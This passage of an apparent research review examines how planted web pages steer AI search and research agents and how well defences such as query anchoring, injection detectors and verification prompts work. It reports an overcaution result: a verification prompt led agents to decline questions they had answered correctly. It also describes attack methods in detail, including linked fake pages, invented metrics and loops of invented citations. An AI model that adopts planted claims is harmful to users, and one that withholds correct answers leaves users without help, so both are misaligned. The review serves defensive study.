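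Their data also make it possible to separate the two factors in the formula. With the model Intern-S1-Pro, the agent DeerFlow adopted the false conclusion in 76% of tasks and WebThinker did so in 55%. DeerFlow received a false document in 94% of tasks and WebThinker in 72%. Once they had received one, they adopted its conclusion at similar rates, 81% and 76%, so most of the difference between the two agents came from what their searches returned.

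A document's position in the search results hardly mattered in this study. False documents succeeded in 66.2% of reports when they were at the top and 64.5% when they were at the bottom. Luo and Chen, however, found that position did matter. They took ten real search results, replaced the main brand in one of them with an invented one, and asked a model for a recommendation. When the altered page came first, models recommended the invented brand in 2% to 27% of cases, depending on the model. When it was anywhere from second to tenth, they did so in 1% to 4%.

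The difference probably comes from what the other pages contained. In the shopping test, nine other pages usually named real brands that answered the question just as well. Many of the false conclusions that Zhu and colleagues used concerned things that don't exist, such as a feature of a chemistry program. In those cases, as with KidnapRAG's invented person, few other documents offered a competing answer, wherever the false document appeared in the list.

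Competition from genuine pages may also explain why extra poisoned sources matter in some studies and not in others. Zhu and colleagues found that a second, third or fourth false document added little, but in *One Polluted Page Is Enough* the attack's success rate rose almost steadily with the number of altered pages. With the top three pages altered, the success rate ranged from 13% for the most resistant of 12 models to 74% for the least. The average success rate was 82% for restaurants but 23% for phones and computers, where models can already name the leading brands.

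*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models from 2024 judged whether claims were true. The models gave a wrong verdict in 7.9% of cases without an attack and in 40.2% when one of the ten passages they retrieved was false. Three false passages raised the rate to 55.8%, and five raised it to only 57.9%. Plain text in the style of a news agency misled the models more often than formal text full of citations, the reverse of what Zhu and colleagues found for research reports. How well a style misleads models may therefore depend on the task.

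The highest figure comes from SafeSearch, a set of 300 tests by Dong and colleagues (2026). They inserted one unreliable website, written by a language model, into real search results. According to Luo and colleagues, the attack succeeded in 90.5% of cases against the most vulnerable configuration, in a test where the agent was certain to receive the website. They also report that false claims that are hard to check were the most dangerous.

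### What happens when the agent keeps searching?

An agent that keeps searching after encountering a planted page may find evidence against it. Bi and colleagues tested this with two models, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, on shopping questions with planted pages about invented brands. In one setup, the model searched once, read the top pages and had to answer. In the other, it could search repeatedly and choose which pages to open. Repeated searching made both models less likely to recommend an invented brand, including on questions where the model encountered planted pages in both setups.

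It did not clearly make them better at recognizing that the evidence was unreliable. The agents may have avoided the invented brand mainly because they found better-documented real ones. They rarely investigated the brand itself. Across all ten agents in the study, only about 2% of the runs in which an agent encountered a planted page included a search to check the brand and then a visit to a new, independent source.

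Breadcrumbing, an attack by Li and colleagues (2026), is designed to keep further searches from diluting the planted evidence. According to Luo and colleagues, an attacker who can add one entry to the results of every search and coordinate those entries succeeds significantly more often than one who injects a single page. They conclude that researchers should count the entries an attacker can insert per round of searching, rather than in total.

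As an illustration not taken from either paper, suppose each search returns ten new pages. After five searches, a single planted page makes up 2% of what the agent has received. An attacker who plants one of the ten pages in every search keeps a 10% share, however long the agent continues. This attacker also benefits because agents tend to draw on recent results when they write the next query, and the latest results always include a planted page.

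Breadcrumbing requires control of the search results, for example through a malicious search tool. But a page that many queries retrieve could have a similar effect without it. In the *ITER* data described earlier, more than half of the documents an agent opened came up again in a later search. WARP targets pages that come up repeatedly, so its success rates may depend partly on repetition. But the researchers recorded only whether a run received the altered page at least once, so their results don't show whether repetition mattered.

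Some tests that use only one page show it to the agent repeatedly. In *EcoGEO*, the search tool placed a page about an invented product fifth in the first list of results and in every later list, unless the agent searched for the product by name. With this one page, agents recommended the product in 36% to 61% of runs, across three models and two sets of questions. The rate would presumably be lower if the page appeared only once.

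More searching doesn't always help the agent. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), a study of search agents with a tampered retriever, notes that an agent can reject a planted page or recover in a later round. It also notes that genuine but irrelevant passages can prolong the search.

### Is a group of pages stronger than one?

An attacker can make a claim look independently confirmed by creating several pages that repeat it, such as an institute's website, a news story and a forum thread. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* includes an attack that tests whether agents mistake this variety for independent confirmation.

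Bi and colleagues isolated the effect of apparent agreement by keeping the number of planted pages the same and changing only their content. They planted 770 pages, five for each of 154 brands. In the first version, the pages only asserted that the brand was good. The second put the claim in ordinary-looking guides and reviews. The third added ratings, certificates, test reports and customer feedback that seemed to support each other.

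A judge model scored how well the agents recognized the evidence as unreliable, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average fell from 1.02 with the simplest pages to 0.33 with the most elaborate ones. The effect on recommendations was much smaller. In runs where they encountered a planted page, the ten agents endorsed the invented brand 43% of the time in the first version, 48% in the second and 51% in the third (averages calculated from the paper's figures for each agent). Kimi-K3 did slightly better against the most elaborate pages than against the simplest. Apparent agreement made the deception harder to recognize, but bare assertions on five pages were already fairly effective.

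*EcoGEO* compares one page with several more directly. It tests a single page, six unlinked pages, and six linked pages with a buying guide as the entry point. The table shows the results for 64 product questions. A follow-up search counts if the agent looked for the invented product by name.

| Model | Recommended: one page | Recommended: six separate pages | Recommended: linked pages | Follow-up search: one page | Follow-up search: six separate pages | Follow-up search: linked pages |
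|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 36% | 39% | 67% | 20% | 6% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 48% | 56% | 9% | 34% | 20% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 61% | 75% | 19% | 22% | 31% |

Every model recommended the product most often when the planted pages were linked. Claude recommended it more often with linked pages than with separate ones, even though it looked the product up less often. This is partly because links let an agent reach more planted pages without writing a query. When the researchers made GPT-5.1 open the buying guide first, adding links raised recommendations from 77% to 89%, while follow-up searches fell from 50% to 47%.

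These differences come from small samples, and the paper reports no significance tests. The comparison also changes several things, because the linked set has an extra page and its buying guide appeals to someone who wants product advice. GPT-5.1 opened the first planted result in 42% of runs with the guide and 14% with the single page, so the guide's appeal as a search result could explain part of the improvement.

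Sources that agree can mislead an agent even when every page is true. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave agents accurate answers to questions that closely resembled the user's. For instance, an agent asked to name the official winner of the Oscar for Best Picture received a correct statement about the film the presenters had announced first. Across 12 combinations of model and question set, accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average and by 17.3 at most.

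Each question had ten such records, so this did not test the effect of a single source. True records apparently do more harm when they agree with one another. In an additional test, Tongyi DeepResearch answered 49.5% of questions correctly when all ten records supported the same neighbouring answer, and 73% when they supported several different ones.

The damage also depended on whether the agent opened the added records. On one collection, search results displayed these records in every run examined. Tongyi opened at least one in 74 of 100 runs, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in 2. Tongyi's accuracy on that collection fell by 17.3 points and Gemini's by 3.3.

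### Has anyone tested a commercial product?

Luo and colleagues found no study among their 34 in which a commercial research product retrieved a planted page through its own web search and then used it. The main obstacle is ethical, because researchers can't intercept such a product's searches and would have to publish false pages where real users could find them.

Zhu and colleagues came closest when they tested Gemini Deep Research by supplying their false documents as local sources and leaving its normal web search on. With one document, 27% of reports adopted the false conclusion. With three, 54% did, and further documents made little difference. The source's apparent authority mattered much more than it had for the open-source agents. When the papers were attributed to obscure institutions, 8% of reports adopted the false conclusion, compared with 54% when they were attributed to prestigious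 ones.

The survey's finding stands because this was not an end-to-end attack. The user supplied the documents, so Google's search ranking and filters could not exclude them. Gemini may also give extra weight to documents from the user. Still, the result shows that access to the real web was not enough to protect Gemini from a false document it had received.

For WARP, Zhang and colleagues could only count the pages that the commercial products cited when not under attack. Sites open to public contributions accounted for 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's 5,157 citations and 3 of OpenAI Deep Research's 748. Gemini repeatedly cited at least one such page in each of the 11 topics, so an attacker would have plausible targets. OpenAI's low figure is harder to interpret, because an agent can read a page and use it in planning without citing it.

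In March 2026, a Chinese television programme investigated companies that plant false reviews to influence AI recommendations. According to Bi and colleagues, the investigation spread reviews, rankings and testimonials for a nonexistent fitness tracker called Apollo-9, and several chatbots then listed it among their top choices. Deployed chatbots can therefore pick up planted material from the live web. But the campaign used many pages and targeted ordinary chatbots. There is no measured success rate or record of how it affected their searches.

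Tests of commercial models are more common, but they leave out much of the product. *EcoGEO* used GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a search tool the researchers built. A company's own research agent may use different instructions, search rankings and safety filters, any of which could change the result.

### Did the investigation change, or only the answer?

The studies differ in how much they recorded between the first search and the final report. The table's entries for SafeSearch and Breadcrumbing are based on descriptions in Luo and colleagues' survey.

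| Study | What the attacker adds | What the results show about the search |
|---|---|---|
| WARP | A sentence on one recurring page | Whether the page arrived, but not how later queries changed |
| SafeSearch | One unreliable website | No reported measure of changed queries |
| Zhu and colleagues | One to five false documents | Whether the documents arrived, but not how later queries changed |
| Luo and Chen | An invented brand on one or more pages | Nothing, because the model can't search again |
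| Breadcrumbing | One entry in every round of results | No reported measure of changed queries |
| Bi and colleagues | Five pages per invented brand | Whether the agent checked the brand and changed its mind |
| *EcoGEO* | One page, or six or more | Searches for the product and links followed |
| *Lazy Grounding* | Ten true but misleading records | One described case of a redirected search |
| Zhan and colleagues | False passages, or loops of invented papers | Steps wasted in the loops |

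A search for an invented product, as in *EcoGEO*, changes the agent's path but not necessarily its goal. A buyer who has just read about a promising product would also want to know more about it. The redirected search in *Lazy Grounding* was likewise still meant to answer the user's question, but it relied on a true statement that didn't apply. Tongyi had to find the identification number of a chemical compound and received the figure 325.8. It correctly identified this as a molecular weight, but then searched for a compound with that weight and gave the wrong compound's number.

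Zhan and colleagues interfered with the search more directly, by building loops. They added invented papers to a copy of a real citation network, with references that led from one invented paper to the next and back again. Each agent had ten tool calls. Among the four agents that regularly followed references, between 25% and 96% of runs entered a loop. Agents wasted between 44% and 73% of their steps there, depending on the model, and those steps could have served the user. The attack worked without making the agents believe anything false, but it didn't give them a new question either.

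The researchers conclude that resisting false passages and avoiding loops are independent abilities, but their results give this mixed support. Among four of the five models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on both tests and Qwen2.5-72B did worst on both. The fifth, Llama-3, looked safe from loops mainly because it rarely followed references. The stronger evidence for independence is that text features that predicted one kind of failure barely predicted the other, scoring .55 to .58 on a measure where .5 is guessing. Either way, testing an agent on false claims is a poor substitute for testing where it goes next.

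The best evidence that a single document can change the plan itself comes from the FORGE runs with one planted article. KidnapRAG, by contrast, lost most of its effectiveness when the researchers merged its chain of documents into one.

How the agents plan may explain the difference. A page in the first search can influence every subtask on the list that FORGE's agent writes, whereas KidnapRAG's agents can return to the user's question at each hop. If so, one well-placed page could be enough to redirect an agent that plans in advance, while an agent that plans as it goes would usually have to encounter planted material repeatedly before it was redirected. Neither study tested this by giving the same page to both kinds of agent.

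## Does restating the original question at each hop keep the agent on course?

Re-anchoring repeats the original question in the planning step at every hop. Pan and colleagues' version roughly halved PRISM, the weighted share of a report's claims that match the planted narrative. But they tested it on only ten questions, and their new prompts also added another instruction, so re-anchoring may not account for the whole drop. Luo and colleagues tried a filter that discards follow-up queries too unlike the user's question. It reduced searches for their invented metric but did not change how often the attacker's product won.

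### Why it should help

Suppose an agent planned each search from the latest pages alone, so that $x_{t+1} = f(R(x_t))$. If one page turned a search about commercial fusion toward sonofusion, the next results would be about sonofusion, and so would the agent's next queries. Nothing in the planner's input would mention commercial fusion, so the agent could return to it only by luck. In the toy model of recovery, this agent's chance of returning to the question is close to zero at each hop. Re-anchoring is meant to raise that chance.

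*When the Web Page Fights Back* (Pridgen, 2026) recommends planning each query against the user's original intent, so that a single poisoned page can't redefine the goal for every later step. Pridgen wrote it for You.com, which sells search services to developers of AI agents, and offers no test of the advice. Pridgen also warns against relying on prompts alone, whereas the version of this approach that Pan and colleagues tested only changes prompts.

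Some developers restate the question for reasons unrelated to security. *TreeSeeker* (2026) describes a search system that can abandon one line of research and return to another. Its planning prompt includes the original task and tells the agent to favour goals relevant to it and to check after each round whether it can already answer the question. Without such reminders, an agent may get stuck on a detail. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that ran three further searches about a single film when it should have moved on to the next part of its task.

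How much restating the question helps depends on what is already in the planner's context. A ReAct agent has the user's question at the top of its context throughout, so repeating it only makes it more prominent. At the deeper levels of gpt-researcher, the planner works from the previous research goal and follow-up questions, and the user's words may be missing. Restating the question should therefore matter more in an agent like gpt-researcher.

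The evidence is mixed on whether restating the question helps agents that already have it. In the KidnapRAG tests, a reminder of the task after the retrieved text helped one model a great deal and another not at all. *Inherited Goal Drift* reports a similar split in a stock-trading task where models took over from a weaker agent that had drifted. Stating the goal more explicitly in the system prompt helped some models resist the drift, depending on the model family.

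### How Root Query Anchoring works

Root Query Anchoring (RQA), which Pan and colleagues designed as a defence against FORGE, has three steps:

1. The system stores the root query $q$ when the run begins.
2. When the planner turns retrieved evidence into subtasks, its prompt contains $q$ as well as the current subtask.
3. When the model condenses its reading into notes and proposes questions for the next round, that prompt contains both as well.

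Restating the original question changes planning at the deeper levels from $L_s(t, D_t)$ to $L_s(q, t, D_t)$, where $q$ is the original question, $t$ is the current subtask, and $D_t$ is the set of documents retrieved for it. If those documents are about sonofusion, the planner's input now also includes the user's question about the current status of commercial fusion.

The first list of subtasks is a partial exception. The unprotected planner already had the root query when it wrote that list, but planted articles still influenced the list. RQA can improve that list only through the other wording in its prompt.

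RQA needs no retraining and doesn't remove any documents. Pan and colleagues say the agent in the fusion example detected and rejected the subtask on sonofusion, but RQA as they define it has no separate step that rejects anything. The planner can still write such a subtask, and in that run 32.2% of subtasks still fitted the attacker's narrative, down from 77.4%. The planted share of the retrieved material fell from 85.8% to 37.5%, and PRISM fell from 48.5% to 26.8%.

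### How large and how certain is the effect?

The main test of RQA used ten questions, two from each of the study's five categories, with five planted articles per question. Pan and colleagues then repeated the test on two other agents. The table gives average PRISM, with standard deviations across questions where the paper reports them.

| Agent | Attack alone | Attack with RQA | Fall in points | Relative fall |
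|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-researcher | 38.5% | 18.3% | 20.2 | 52% |
| DeerFlow | 15.9% (SD 17.0) | 6.6% (SD 11.1) | 9.3 | 58% |
| Perplexica | 7.5% (SD 6.3) | 4.0% (SD 4.6) | 3.5 | 47% |

PRISM fell by about half in all three. The absolute drop was smaller for DeerFlow and Perplexica because the attack had done less damage there.

Ten questions are few when the scores vary this much. If the two sets of DeerFlow scores were independent samples, the standard error of the difference between their averages would be

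$$\sqrt{\frac{17.0^2 + 11.1^2}{10}} \approx 6.4 \text{ points}.$$

The 9.3-point fall is then about 1.45 standard errors, and the same calculation for Perplexica gives 1.4. A difference needs to be a little over two standard errors to pass the usual significance test, so chance could plausibly explain either result on its own.

This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because both conditions used the same ten questions. A question that is easy to poison without RQA is likely to remain relatively easy to poison with it, and a paired comparison accounts for that. If the correlation between the two sets of DeerFlow scores were .8, the standard error would be 3.3 points and the fall would be 2.8 standard errors. The fall would pass the usual significance test with any correlation above about .64. Pan and colleagues don't report scores for individual questions, so nobody else can run the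 paired test.

The paper reports no standard deviations for gpt-researcher. If its scores varied as much as DeerFlow's, the 20.2-point fall would be about three standard errors, even in an unpaired comparison. The main result is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, though its exact size is uncertain.

Report quality also rose on gpt-researcher, from 0.500 to 0.617. Pan and colleagues measured it with RACE, a score from the benchmark DeepResearch Bench in which a judge model compares each report with a reference report. RACE divides the report's mark by the sum of the two reports' marks, so a report as good as the reference scores 0.5. The unprotected agent scored 0.5000, which suggests that its reports served as the reference, although the paper doesn't confirm this.

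If so, the improvement means that anchored reports were better than poisoned ones. That would be welcome but unsurprising, since a report on commercial fusion that keeps returning to sonofusion answers the question badly. Pan and colleagues measured quality only under attack, so they did not test whether RQA makes reports better or worse when nobody has planted a poisoned source, as in most research runs.

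### Was it the anchoring that helped?

Besides restating the question, the RQA prompts ask for new questions that cover different aspects of the topic, such as time, geography, mechanisms and contrasts. That request alone could lower PRISM. A planner that has to write one question about dates, one about countries, one about how reactors work and one comparing approaches has less room for several questions about sonofusion. The comparison question might also retrieve genuine pages that contradict the planted ones.

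The request for diversity could also explain part of the rise in quality, because a report that covers more sides of a topic is likely to impress a judge. Pan and colleagues attribute the rise to anchoring, which keeps the report on the user's topic. Both explanations are plausible, and the study can't separate them because it includes no ablation (a version of the defence with one part removed). No agent had the root query without the request for diversity, or the reverse.

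Pan and colleagues released code with a single switch that turns the whole defence on or off, so anyone separating the two parts would have to edit the prompts. They would also need their own planted articles, because Pan and colleagues withheld theirs to prevent misuse.

Paraphrasing, a defence that involves no anchoring, also lowered PRISM by 13.9 points on the same ten questions. Some of the 20.2-point fall may therefore come from how easily changes to the process disrupt the attack.

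### A filter that changed the searches but not the recommendation

Luo and colleagues tested a defence they call root-query anchoring against agenda seeding, their attack that uses an invented metric. The defence discards any follow-up query whose embedding has too low a cosine similarity to the embedding of the user's question. They set the threshold so that about 90% of follow-up queries from unattacked runs would pass. They write that they followed FORGE, but their defence is different from FORGE's.

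The table shows the results for Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with 160 runs in each condition.

| Outcome under agenda seeding | No defence | Similarity filter |
|---|---|---|
| A follow-up query named the invented metric | 75.6% | 54.4% |
| The attacker's product was the top pick | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| The best product was the top pick | 73.1% | 75.0% |

The filter kept the metric out of the follow-up queries in 34 more runs, but the attacker's product still won 32 of 160 runs. In a smaller test with Kimi-K3, the product won 30% of runs with or without the filter.

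Luo and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that searches for the metric stay on the user's topic, so many scored as high as ordinary follow-up queries, and the filter discarded only 39% of them. An agent can write more than one such search, and a single one that gets through may be enough. If the filter caught each search independently 39% of the time, at least one of two would get through 85% of the time.

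The second reason is that the agent often retrieved the planted pages in the first round, before there were any follow-up queries to discard. A defence that only controls what the agent searches for next can't remove a criterion the agent has already read about.

RQA changes what the planner sees before it writes a query, whereas the filter lets the planner write as before and then deletes some of the queries, without giving a reason or requesting better ones. The two studies also used different agents, models, attacks and measures of harm, so the filter result is not a failed replication of RQA. The results are compatible because FORGE leads the agent to a side issue, while agenda seeding keeps it on the topic.

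RQA would probably do little against agenda seeding, though nobody has tried it. If a planner has just read that an index predicts long-term satisfaction, a reminder that the user wants the best power station still leaves it with good reason to search for that index. This is because the reminder restores the topic without specifying what "best" means.

### Training an agent to check its own searches

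Another approach is to train agents to check whether a search did what they intended. In *RE-Searcher*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to write down a goal before each search and then judge whether the results meet it. If they don't, the model rewrites the query and tries again with the same goal; otherwise it moves on to a new one.

Training began with about 1,000 example runs in this format. The models then practised on questions with known answers and earned rewards mainly for answering correctly. They also earned a small reward for each search if a second model, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with their judgement of the results. The judgements were close to random without this extra reward. Adding it raised accuracy by 6 to 7 percentage points on two collections of multi-hop questions and by about one point on two others.

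In one run, a search returned pages about a novel with the same title as the work the agent wanted. The agent recognized the mismatch, changed one keyword and found the right page. The check handles this kind of accidental drift well.

Fu and colleagues also tested the effect of adding, removing or replacing one word in the first query. The trained agents lost far fewer correct answers than Search-R1, an earlier agent trained to search, and the 7-billion-parameter version held up about as well as GPT-4o. But the paper contains no experiment with a poisoned source, so its claim of resilience to misleading signals applies to badly worded queries, not attacks.

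The result may not carry over, because the agent compares what it finds with the goal it has just written, and it writes each new goal after reading earlier pages. If a planted page has convinced it that it needs to learn about sonofusion, a planted article on sonofusion would meet that goal, and the check would pass even though the agent had drifted. To catch the drift, the agent would also have to compare the goal with the user's question.

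*BOUND* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) bases a training method on that second comparison. It distinguishes three forms of drift that occur without an attacker: an agent may start pursuing a related person or thing, drop one of the question's conditions, or wander into a side topic. In one case, an agent trained by a more conventional method was asked for a game released between 2001 and 2007. It dropped the dates when it rewrote its query and answered *It Takes Two*, which came out in 2021.

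In their method, a larger teacher model reviews the steps of a small search agent. Before judging a step, the teacher writes a brief that records the original target, the key conditions, the confirmed evidence, what is still missing and whether the search has drifted. If it finds an error, it proposes a better step. The small agent learns from pairs of better and worse steps. It never receives the briefs, so it doesn't need them as reminders when it runs.

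To test whether the briefs help, Niu and colleagues also trained agents with teachers that didn't write briefs. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions with a fixed collection of documents, accuracy was 29.6% with briefs and 21.2% without. With a different teacher, the figures were 24.3% and 19.8%. The comparison removes only the brief, so it is better evidence than the RQA study that a record of the original target helps. But the brief contains a summary of the evidence as well as the question, and the experiment didn't include an attacker.

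Another of their comparisons suggests that a corrected query works better when the text that misled the agent is removed. When the trained agent decides to change direction, the system normally removes the passages from the agent's latest search. Accuracy fell from 29.6% to 26.0% when those passages stayed in the context. RQA leaves such passages in the context.

Niu and colleagues also inspected 50 briefs by hand. The teacher reliably preserved the original target and conditions. Most of its errors were in describing what was missing and judging whether the search had drifted. So a model can restate the question correctly and still misjudge whether its search is helping to answer it.

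### When the agent ought to change direction

Re-anchoring could also stop an agent from learning something the user would have wanted to know. Luo and colleagues make this objection to query anchoring in general, because legitimate exploration also moves away from the question. Changing the angle is the most common step in ordinary searches.

A similarity filter is more likely than a restated question to block a useful search. A strict filter might discard the search for "Mack Rides headquarters" because it shares no words with the question about Lost Gravity. A planner that has both the question and the evidence can infer why the search is useful.

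Luo and colleagues' filter discarded 9.1% of normal follow-up queries, but the agents still picked the best product in every unattacked run. This result is reassuring only for easy questions, because general searches in the sandbox were enough to find the right answer even without some of the follow-up queries. A multi-hop question may depend on a single query, and nobody has measured how much the filter hurts performance on such questions.

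Sometimes the evidence shows that the original question needs to change, for example because it assumes something false. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) proposes two loops for this. An inner loop compares each query with the original question and flags large departures. An outer loop, which runs less often, checks whether the accumulated evidence justifies a new question or whether the new question merely matches what the agent is already searching for. According to the paper, the inner loop isn't enough by itself because a weakened version of the goal may already have become normal in the agent's working text. The proposal has no experiment behind it, and it would have trouble with FORGE, whose planted articles are meant to look like accumulated evidence.

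The user may also change the question. *SteerSearch* (2026) reports that when users changed their request partway through a search, a model trained on fixed questions often looked up the right evidence for the new request and then answered the old one. Restating the original question at every hop would presumably make this worse. *InterDeepResearch* (2026) argues that people should be able to add requirements and redirect an agent as new findings emerge, without starting again.

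These cases suggest anchoring the agent to the user's latest instructions and letting only the user change them. A page could then prompt the agent to propose a new direction, but couldn't change the direction by itself. However, the agent would have to stop and ask, and many people use a research agent so they can leave it to work alone.

### Attackers who stay close, and questions that give little to hold on to

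Pan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could adapt to RQA by matching planted articles more closely to the wording of the root query. The articles would then keep turning up in anchored searches, and questions about them would look relevant. No one has tested RQA against an attacker who knows the agent uses it.

Even so, anchoring would make such an attacker's job harder on well-covered topics. FORGE and KidnapRAG gain an advantage by sending agents to places where genuine pages are scarce, and anchoring would remove that advantage. The protection would be much weaker on subjects that few people write about.

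How well re-anchoring works also depends on how much the root query specifies, because repeating a vague question doesn't make it more specific. *AgentIR* (2026) points out that a search query often leaves out much of what the user has in mind. A user's first question can do the same. "What is the current status of commercial nuclear fusion?" doesn't exclude sonofusion, and a planner could reasonably decide that an unconventional method belongs in the answer. If the user had asked when a particular magnetic fusion project expects to produce electricity, a subtask on sonofusion would look out of place.

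RQA should therefore work best on narrow questions, which may need it least. Without any defence, FORGE did more than twice as much damage to forecasts as to comparisons of methods. Pan and colleagues report only RQA's average across all categories, each with two questions, so their results don't show whether RQA protects the open-ended questions that are easiest to redirect.

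## Which other defences protect the research plan?

Each of the other defences researchers have tested protects a research plan against only some attacks. Injection detectors work when a page contains a command, filters work when planted text looks unusual, and wider retrieval works when genuine pages outnumber planted ones. Telling the agent to verify what it reads helped against an invented criterion, but it also made the agent decline questions it had been answering correctly. Fixing the whole plan before the agent reads anything would stop pages from changing it, but would also prevent the agent from following up on what it finds.

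### Defences that look for commands

An injection detector checks each page for text written to command an AI system. Luo and colleagues used the model Qwen3.8-Flash as a detector in their shopping tests and discarded every page it flagged. It flagged all the pages that contained commands and no ordinary pages. Without the detector, the attacker's product was the top pick in 5 of 160 runs under the command attack and in the top two in 11. With the detector, both numbers fell to zero.

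Agenda seeding pages contain no commands, so the detector flagged none of them. The attacker's product won 32 of 160 runs both with and without the detector. The detector also has to read every page, which raised token use in unattacked runs by about 69%.

Another approach, separating instructions from data, marks retrieved text as data or trains the model to ignore any commands in it. Neither this nor detection did much to stop the attack that used only true statements.

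Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested how much a detector can learn from a text alone. They generated 4,200 pairs of emails to an AI assistant. The two emails in each pair differed in only one clause, which in one version claimed that someone had already authorized the assistant to reply. Two of Meta's detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where guessing would score 0.5. Even a detector with a perfect score could not have told whether the claim was true, because that depends on what the user had authorized. Similarly, the text of a page about an invented load stability index doesn't reveal whether the index is real.

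They also tested SecAlign, a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to resist injection. When the user had asked only for a summary, the original Llama wrongly replied to 54% of the emails that claimed authorization, and SecAlign replied to 88%. In another test, both models ignored commands hidden in emails. But when the user asked for warnings about suspicious content, Llama flagged 90% of these attacks and SecAlign flagged only 55%. These results come from an email assistant and one trained model, so they may not apply to search agents. They do show that training a model to resist injected commands doesn't necessarily improve its judgement of other claims.

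### Filtering and diluting the evidence

Pan and colleagues tested three defences that don't depend on finding a command. Paraphrasing rewords the query, so that articles written to match the original wording may rank lower. Perplexity filtering removes text to which a language model assigns a low probability. Wider retrieval, which they call knowledge expansion, fetches more documents so that planted ones make up a smaller share.

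The table shows the results on the same ten questions used to test Root Query Anchoring (RQA). The RACE score again measures report quality.

| Defence | PRISM | Report quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 0.500 |
| Paraphrasing | 24.6% | 0.489 |
| Perplexity filtering | 29.3% | 0.497 |
| Wider retrieval (20 documents) | 23.9% | 0.506 |

All three defences helped, but ten questions are too few to show which is best. None of them changed report quality much. Wider retrieval lowered PRISM by 14.6 points, nearly three quarters of RQA's reduction, but raised quality by only 0.006, compared with 0.117 for RQA. RQA therefore probably improved reports more through its other effects, such as prompting for varied questions, than by reducing the number of planted claims.

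For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives each token after reading the previous ones. If every token had a probability of 1/20, perplexity would be 20. Some attacks use strings of odd words that score very high, but a fluent false article can score the same as a true one. The FORGE researchers had deliberately produced articles that would look normal to such filters, so the 9.2-point fall is surprising. The paper doesn't explain it, and some of it may be chance. Luo and colleagues cite another study in which perplexity filters, safety classifiers and paraphrasing detected none of the attacks that relied on meaning and persuasion.

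Retrieving more documents per search can dilute planted material. If a search returns 20 documents and the attacker has planted five, at most a quarter of the results are planted, compared with 52% of what the agent retrieved in the main FORGE test. But an attacker can respond by planting more articles, and an obscure subject may not have enough genuine pages to outnumber them.

A related method, RobustRAG, produces a separate answer from each document and then combines the answers. It can guarantee a limit on the damage if the number of poisoned documents stays below a set bound. According to Luo and colleagues, such guarantees cover only a single round of retrieval and don't apply when one round's evidence determines the next round's queries.

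Filtering by publisher is another option, but it fails against attackers who edit pages on reputable sites. Excluding every site that accepts public contributions would deprive the agent of useful information.

### Telling the agent to verify

Luo and colleagues also tested a prompt that told the agent to cross-check its sources and to distrust metrics that came from only a few sources or from promotional ones. The prompt let the agent draw conclusions only from claims that several independent sources confirmed. Under agenda seeding, the prompt cut the attacker's wins from 20.0% of runs to 8.8%. In the smaller test with Kimi-K3, it cut them from 30% to zero.

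Without an attack, however, the share of runs in which the agent picked the best product fell from 100% to 86.2%. The agent missed the best product in 22 of 160 runs, and in 20 of those 22 it gave no top pick. Most of the losses came from DeepSeek, which needed the least protection because it already resisted agenda seeding well. DeepSeek lost 19 of its 80 correct answers, while Qwen lost 3.

Under attack, the prompt also reduced correct picks from 73.1% to 66.2%, because the agent declined to choose in 22.5% of runs. When it did choose, it was correct about 85% of the time, up from roughly 73% without the prompt. The prompt is worthwhile only if a bad recommendation does more harm than no recommendation and attacks are common enough to justify the answers lost in ordinary use.

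The prompt relies on doubt leading to correction, but in these tests agents that had doubts mostly stayed silent. The cautionary prompt that Bi and colleagues tried also rarely changed agents' minds.

### Fixing the plan before reading

A more radical defence prevents retrieved text from determining the agent's actions. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model writes its full list of actions before it reads any outside text, and the system doesn't let the model change the list afterwards. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes this as planning "in a trusted state".

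Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe an assistant that has to email today's schedule to the user's boss. It plans to read the calendar and then send one email to a fixed address. A malicious calendar entry can't add another action or change the recipient, but it can change the email's contents.

In CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, the model writes a short program that calls tools and passes outside text to separate models that have no tool access. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the system also checks each tool call against rules about where its data came from. It could therefore refuse to send private information to an address that came from a web page.

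These designs can protect actions such as sending, buying or writing files. Luo and colleagues conclude that they can't protect the direction of research, because the planner has to choose its next query from what it has read.

For some questions, the agent could still plan the sequence in advance. A program for the Lost Gravity question could search for the manufacturer, store the name as $m$, and then search for where $m$ builds its rides. It couldn't add a fourth step about the ride's safety. But a false page could supply the wrong $m$ and so change the wording of the second search, in which case fixing the number of searches does little good.

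Another of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' patterns might work better against invented criteria. In this pattern, a separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as a number or a yes or no, and another step combines the answers. They list it as suitable for a product recommender. If the system asked only for capacity, weight and price, a page about load stability couldn't add its index to the comparison. The system would also exclude real criteria that the designer hadn't thought of. The pattern hasn't been tested against agenda seeding.

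The agent in the FORGE tests searches before it plans. An easily tested compromise would be to have it write its first list of subtasks from the question alone and let sources influence only later rounds. The first list would be free of planted ideas, though it might miss recent developments that the model doesn't know about.

### Guards at several stages

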